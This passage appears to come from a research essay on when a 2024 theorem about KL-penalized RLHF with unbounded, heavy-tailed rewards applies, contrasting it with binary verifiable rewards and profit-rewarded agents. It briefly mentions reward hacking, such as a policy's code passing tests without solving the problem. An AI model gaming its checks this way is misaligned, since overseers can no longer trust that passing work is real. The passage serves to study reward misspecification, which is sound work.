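The 2024 result matters for a system only if its developers rely on a KL penalty or limit and train on a reward that can become very large. Published research still commonly uses this setup. Laidlaw and colleagues described the KL penalty as current practice in RLHF, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues presented a KL constraint as the standard formulation. A typical reward model also has no built-in maximum score. But these papers describe research conventions and don't establish which penalties or reward limits the largest developers use in late 2026.

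Training on verifiable rewards often doesn't meet the second condition. If a program checks each answer and returns 0 or 1, a policy within 0.012 nats of the base can raise its average reward by at most 0.08, so the policies in Theorem 1 can't exist. The check can still be wrong, as when code passes the tests without solving the problem, but that failure doesn't need a heavy tail.

Theorem 1 does not apply if developers drop the KL penalty entirely, but the questions about dependent error and strong selection remain. The theorem is more likely to apply to an agent rewarded for profit or another open-ended outcome than to a chatbot, provided that the agent's developers leave large rewards unclipped and use KL divergence to keep it near a trusted policy.
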